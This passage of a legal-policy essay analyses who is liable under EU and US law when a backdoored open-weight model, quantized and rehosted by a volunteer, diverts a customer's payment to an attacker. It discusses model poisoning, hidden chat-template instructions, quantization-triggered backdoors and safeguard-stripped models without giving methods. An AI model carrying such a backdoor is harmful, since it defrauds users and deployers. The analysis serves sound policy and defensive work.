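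Hugging Face has generally preferred to keep its site open and deal with problems as they arise. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes relying on user reports, good documentation and warning tags, and its *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises working with uploaders to resolve conflicts.

The most prominent dispute in 2026 was over models without safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for "offensive cyber" but left up similar models, some from the same developer. The company didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks making such models available to everyone is unhelpful. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, argues that removing them just makes a model answer questions and doesn't mean anyone will misuse it.

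That argument is mostly about harm to third parties, but a ban would affect downloaders too. Banning uncensored models would have removed the bait that November's attackers used, but it might also have sent users to less careful sites. Something similar happened in 2025, when Civitai banned AI models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users copied the models to Hugging Face. Anyone who downloaded one of those copies had to trust both the person who made the model and the person who copied it.

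Checks that add little work for honest uploaders are probably the best place to start. Hugging Face could scan templates for hidden instructions, compare a model's weights with those of its claimed parent, and keep brand-new accounts off the trending list. None of this would require hobbyists to prove their identity. Requiring signatures would be a bigger step, but Sigstore makes signing fairly easy, and the platform could begin with the few models that account for nearly all downloads.

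These decisions may soon be up to Nvidia, which announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised to keep the platform open and not to require developers to use its hardware. It isn't clear whether the sale has been completed. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* page shows no change to the policy up to 21 October.

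## Who answers for the harm under European law

Suppose an attacker trains a backdoor into a clean open model and publishes the result free of charge. A volunteer likes its test scores, quantizes it in good faith and uploads the smaller file. A platform hosts both versions. A company in the EU builds the volunteer's file into an app that reads household bills and prepares the payments. When a customer uploads an invoice from her builder, the model replaces the builder's account number with the attacker's. She approves the payment and loses €5,000. (This example ignores any claim against her bank.)

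Four EU laws apply to some part of this chain. Of these, only the Product Liability Directive exists mainly to compensate injured people, and it probably doesn't cover her loss.

| Law | What it mainly does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Sets duties for those who supply or use AI models and systems | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, without proof of fault | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
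| Cyber Resilience Act | Sets cybersecurity duties for makers of connected hardware and software | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | Regulates online platforms and limits hosts' liability for what users upload | In full since February 2024 |

An app stays under the 1985 product liability rules if it went on sale before the start date of the new rules, which is given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. But the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so an update that puts a different model into an old app could bring the app under the new rules.

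National contract and negligence law still applies alongside all four. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### The originator of the clean model

The customer has little to claim from the originator, because the model it released had no backdoor. Under the AI Act, the originator is the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

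An originator that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to document the model or inform those companies. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that an originator loses this exemption if it makes money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use. Models that pose a systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones, never qualify. A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, unless they fall under the Act's rules on banned practices, high-risk uses or transparency. The Act does not require an originator to check the copies that strangers publish.

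The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that releases a model for research would probably qualify for this exclusion. A large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its cloud service might not, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. That company could still defend itself by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model.

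A manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes modifications by others that it authorises. An open licence lets everyone modify the model, so the customer could argue that the originator authorised the attacker's change. In a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the legal rules, the European Parliament and Council say that merely making it technically possible to add a component doesn't amount to consent. But an open licence gives express permission. A court would probably still reject the customer's argument, because accepting it would make the originator liable for every altered copy in the world, but no court has yet had to decide.

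A file of weights may not legally count as software. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers. The Product Liability Directive counts AI systems as software but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. Both laws also define open-source software by its openly shared source code, which is hard to apply to a model whose training code and data are secret. These doubts matter to people who publish only model files, but they wouldn't help the company, because its finished app is clearly software.

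Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an organisation that gives software away and supports its development over the long term may be an "open-source software steward". A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in software it helps to develop, but the authorities can't fine it for failing to do so. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's July 2026 guidance treats a company that offers both a free and a paid version as a steward for the free one. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities to follow it. Even a steward would probably have no duty to report an attacker's tampered copy, because that copy is somebody else's software.

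### The attacker and the one-third threshold

Tricking someone into sending money to the wrong account is fraud, and the attacker would owe the customer her €5,000 under ordinary national law. But she would first have to identify the attacker. The people behind the malicious models of 2026 used newly created accounts, and a court order is of little use when nobody knows who the attacker is or which country they are in.

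The AI Act adds almost nothing to her case. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for the modification at one third of the computing power used to train the original.

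A common estimate of training compute is

$$
C \approx 6ND
$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model trains on. Suppose the original has 7 billion parameters and its originator trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold is $2.1 \times 10^{23}$. If the attacker fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, that takes about $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations, a million times too few. Editing a chat template takes no training at all.

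A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields gives the threshold as a third of $10^{23}$ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of $10^{25}$ for those with systemic risk. The attacker's operations would still be about 160,000 times below the lower threshold.

The Commission chose a high threshold on purpose. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson says that many European businesses only modify existing models and that small changes shouldn't bring all of a provider's duties. This is reasonable for paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger, since the attacks in the research needed little of it. An attacker would ignore the paperwork anyway, so the threshold matters more for honest modifiers, nearly all of whom also fall below it. The AI Act may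 therefore require nobody between the originator and the company deploying the model to record how it changed. Even a modifier above the threshold is responsible only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

The two product laws look at what a change does, so a small one can count.

| Law | When a modifier takes on the maker's duties | The attacker's backdoor |
|---|---|---|
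| AI Act | The change significantly affects generality, capabilities or systemic risk; as a guide, it uses more than a third of the original training compute | Far too small |
| Product Liability Directive | Product safety rules class the change as substantial, or, if they set no test, it alters performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee and also adds to the danger | Could qualify, if the attacker supplies the model commercially |
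| Cyber Resilience Act | The change affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose | Would probably qualify, on the same condition |

The condition about commercial supply seriously limits the product laws, because it usually decides whether they apply to people who publish altered models free of charge. It is unclear whether giving a model away to steal from its users counts as a commercial activity, but this hardly matters for the attacker, because fraud law applies in any case.

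### The volunteer

The volunteer made the file that did the damage but would probably owe the customer nothing. Quantizing involves little or no training, so it doesn't make the volunteer a provider under the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a hobbyist who gives files away, provided the files count as open-source software. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover the hobbyist either. A link for donations doesn't change that, according to Orrick, even if the donations exceed the costs, but donations that work like an entry fee can.

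If the volunteer offers the best files only to supporters who pay €5 a month, that looks like a commercial activity, and the volunteer could become a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive by substantially modifying the model or by putting their own name on the file. Ordinary quantization is probably not a substantial modification, because it doesn't change the model's purpose. If a court disagreed, the volunteer could try to prove that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. That would be harder for the volunteer than for a mechanic who replaced the brakes on a car whose steering later failed, because the rounding in quantization can change every weight.

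The defence would be weakest in an attack that quantization activates, since the harmful behaviour didn't exist until the volunteer made the file. An innocent volunteer with a few paying supporters could then be liable for injuries without having been careless, while someone who made the same file without being paid would not be. A company that publishes free conversions to promote its paid software runs a similar risk.

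National negligence law could apply to any volunteer, but a careful hobbyist had no particular reason to suspect this model. A volunteer who receives convincing evidence of tampering and leaves the file online would be easier to hold liable.

### The platform

The platform's liability depends mainly on what it knows. Under the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal user-uploaded content if it doesn't know about the content and removes it quickly once it does. In claims for damages, the host also loses this protection if it knows of facts that make the illegality obvious. The Act rules out any general duty to monitor uploads, and hosts that scan files voluntarily, as Hugging Face does, don't lose their protection by doing so.

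A researcher might report the volunteer's file to the platform four days before the company downloads it. The platform then counts as knowing about the file if a careful host could tell from the report, without a detailed legal examination, that the file is illegal. A report that the file contains a trojan would probably be enough if it gave the file's exact address and a way to confirm the finding. A report that a model sometimes changes account numbers is harder to act on, because the platform would have to run the model with the right trigger to check.

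If the platform ignored a good report, it would lose its protection from liability for Friday's download. The customer would still need a claim against the platform under national law, such as negligence, and would have to show that quick removal would have prevented her financial loss.

The content also has to be illegal. A model built to divert payments surely is, but PoisonGPT's false answer about the first person on the moon probably broke no law. A report concerns one item, so it doesn't automatically give the host knowledge of a copy under another account. It gives other platforms no knowledge at all, which is a weakness because the same malicious file can appear on both Hugging Face and Ollama.

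Hosting alone doesn't count as supplying a product under either of the two product laws. There is an exception for marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. A marketplace can be liable if it leads an average consumer to believe that the product comes from the marketplace itself or from a trader it controls, and then fails to identify a responsible supplier within a month of a request. This exception is unlikely to cover a free download from a stranger's account.

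A platform could be a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, which lists hosting among the ways to support open-source software, but only if it also keeps particular products viable. Hugging Face might meet that test for its own software libraries, but probably not for the millions of models that other people upload.

### The company

Customers know to complain to the company that sold them the app, and European law places most of the responsibility on that company. The AI Act is the least important part of that law. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the originator normally keeps the duties for the model, while the company takes on those for the finished system. If the originator has explicitly excluded the EU market, the company can end up with both sets of duties. An app that prepares household payments is unlikely to be in a high-risk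 category, so the company's main duty would be to tell customers that they are dealing with AI.

The Product Liability Directive is much stricter. The company is the manufacturer of the app, whether the app runs on the customer's phone or on the company's server. It is liable for a defective component even if the component was free and its maker is exempt. It owes the full amount even if an attacker helped cause the damage, and its terms of service can't exclude the claim. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, such as a record of which model file it used. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the customer only has to show that a defect is likely.

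All this would give her an excellent claim if the directive covered her loss. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction of data that isn't used professionally. The European Parliament and Council state that purely financial loss shouldn't trigger liability by itself, and €5,000 sent to the wrong account is almost certainly such a loss. If the model had instead deleted her family photographs and she had paid €800 to recover them, the company would owe her the €800 without her having to prove it was careless.

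She would have to rely on national law to recover the €5,000. Her best claim is probably for breach of contract, since she paid for an app that prepares payments and it prepared a payment to a thief. How much she could recover depends on the country and the company's terms, although EU rules on unfair terms limit how far a business can exclude liability to consumers.

Where the directive does apply, the company may argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available at the time, so never having heard of these attacks doesn't help a small company. Researchers have recommended testing quantized files since 2024, so the defence would fail for a model that misbehaved in such a test. It would be much stronger if no known scanner could recover the trigger. Some countries may abolish the defence for certain products.

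The Cyber Resilience Act also sets deadlines for reporting the theft. The incident would probably count as severe, because the model damaged the app's ability to protect important data. If the company learns of the theft at 9 a.m. on Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday to its national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and a final report within a month after that. The company must also inform the affected customers. According to Jones Day, the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover apps that were already on sale. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

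These duties depend on how the company delivers its service. The Act covers software that customers download and any remote processing by the company that the software needs to work. Orrick reports that software people only use remotely is usually outside it. A company could therefore have to report a tampered model under this Act if the model served a phone app, but not if it served a website. According to CMS's *AI in every product*, it makes little legal difference whether the company runs an open model itself or pays for access to a commercial one.

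From 11 December 2027, the company will also have to take due care when it chooses components, including free ones. The European Parliament and Council suggest checking whether a component has a CE mark (the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules), receives regular security updates and is free of known vulnerabilities. They also suggest further security tests. The volunteer's file would have no CE mark and probably no history of updates, and a vulnerability database won't list a backdoor that nobody has found. The company would be left with testing, which can miss a backdoor's trigger. A company that finds a vulnerability will have to report it to whoever maintains the component, so the volunteer would at least receive a warning.

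A company that compensates a customer under the Product Liability Directive can try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable under the directive. In this example, the only other party who might be liable is an attacker whom nobody can identify.

### The United States

American law gives the customer fewer rights that a company can't exclude in its terms. Her claim would mostly fall under state law, and courts disagree about whether strict product liability covers software. For a negligence claim, she would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so she could face much the same obstacle as in Europe. She could sue for breach of contract, but the company's terms may cap what it owes her.

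Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, state that the software comes "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. The company accepted those terms when it used the file, so it would struggle to recover anything from the volunteer or the originator. The customer never agreed to the licence, but that helps her only if she has a claim against the volunteer or the originator.

Platforms have stronger protection in the United States than in Europe. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a host over what its users publish, even after the host has received a complaint. It is unsettled whether a downloadable model counts as that kind of content.

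The AI LEAD Act, a US bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make a deployer who substantially modifies a system liable as if they had developed it. That could cover a company that retrains a model for its own app, but it is a poorer fit for a volunteer who only converts files. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

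### Who should bear the duty

European law leaves most of the cost with the company that chose the model. One reason to divide it differently is that someone else could prevent the harm more cheaply. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) made this idea central to the study of accident law. Under this reasoning, more of the cost of rigged chat templates would fall on the platform, which can scan them far more easily than each deployer can. For a model that turns harmful when quantized, more would fall on whoever makes the quantized file, since they can compare it with the original.

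The best objection is that liability depends on the type of attack, which people often don't know until the harm has happened. A volunteer can't prepare for a duty that a court assigns afterwards. Lawmakers could instead require particular checks in advance, such as a template scan. Attackers would adapt, but they would lose one of their easiest methods.

Charging whoever profits may seem fairer, since a volunteer who earns nothing would pay nothing, but it could make originators pay for copies they don't control. The company sells the app, the platform sells services to its users, and the originator may win customers because its models are popular, including in versions that other people made. All three can buy insurance or raise prices. But an originator can't inspect or recall copies it has never heard of. If it had to pay for the damage they cause, its safest response would be to stop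 publishing weights, and the many people who use open models honestly would lose them.

The case for holding the company responsible is that it chose the model and decided what the model could do. It could have quantized the originator's release itself. It could also have added a few lines of code to check that the account number in each payment matched the one on the invoice. Only the company could have added that check, which would have stopped this theft whatever was hidden in the weights.

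However, a small company can't be expected to find a backdoor that specialists might miss, and some harms are harder to block than a changed account number. Subtly bad medical advice, for example, can't be caught by a simple comparison. Holding the company liable may also push small businesses towards closed models from large suppliers, who can offer them a guarantee.

This is a real burden on the company, but the customer had even less chance of finding the backdoor, and one of them has to bear the loss. The company can insure against it and decide how much to trust the model, so it should compensate her. Platforms should still have to make the checks they can easily do, and unpaid volunteers should have to provide little more than an honest record of what they did. The Product Liability Directive's exclusion of purely financial loss is harder to justify when the product's sole purpose is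 to handle money.
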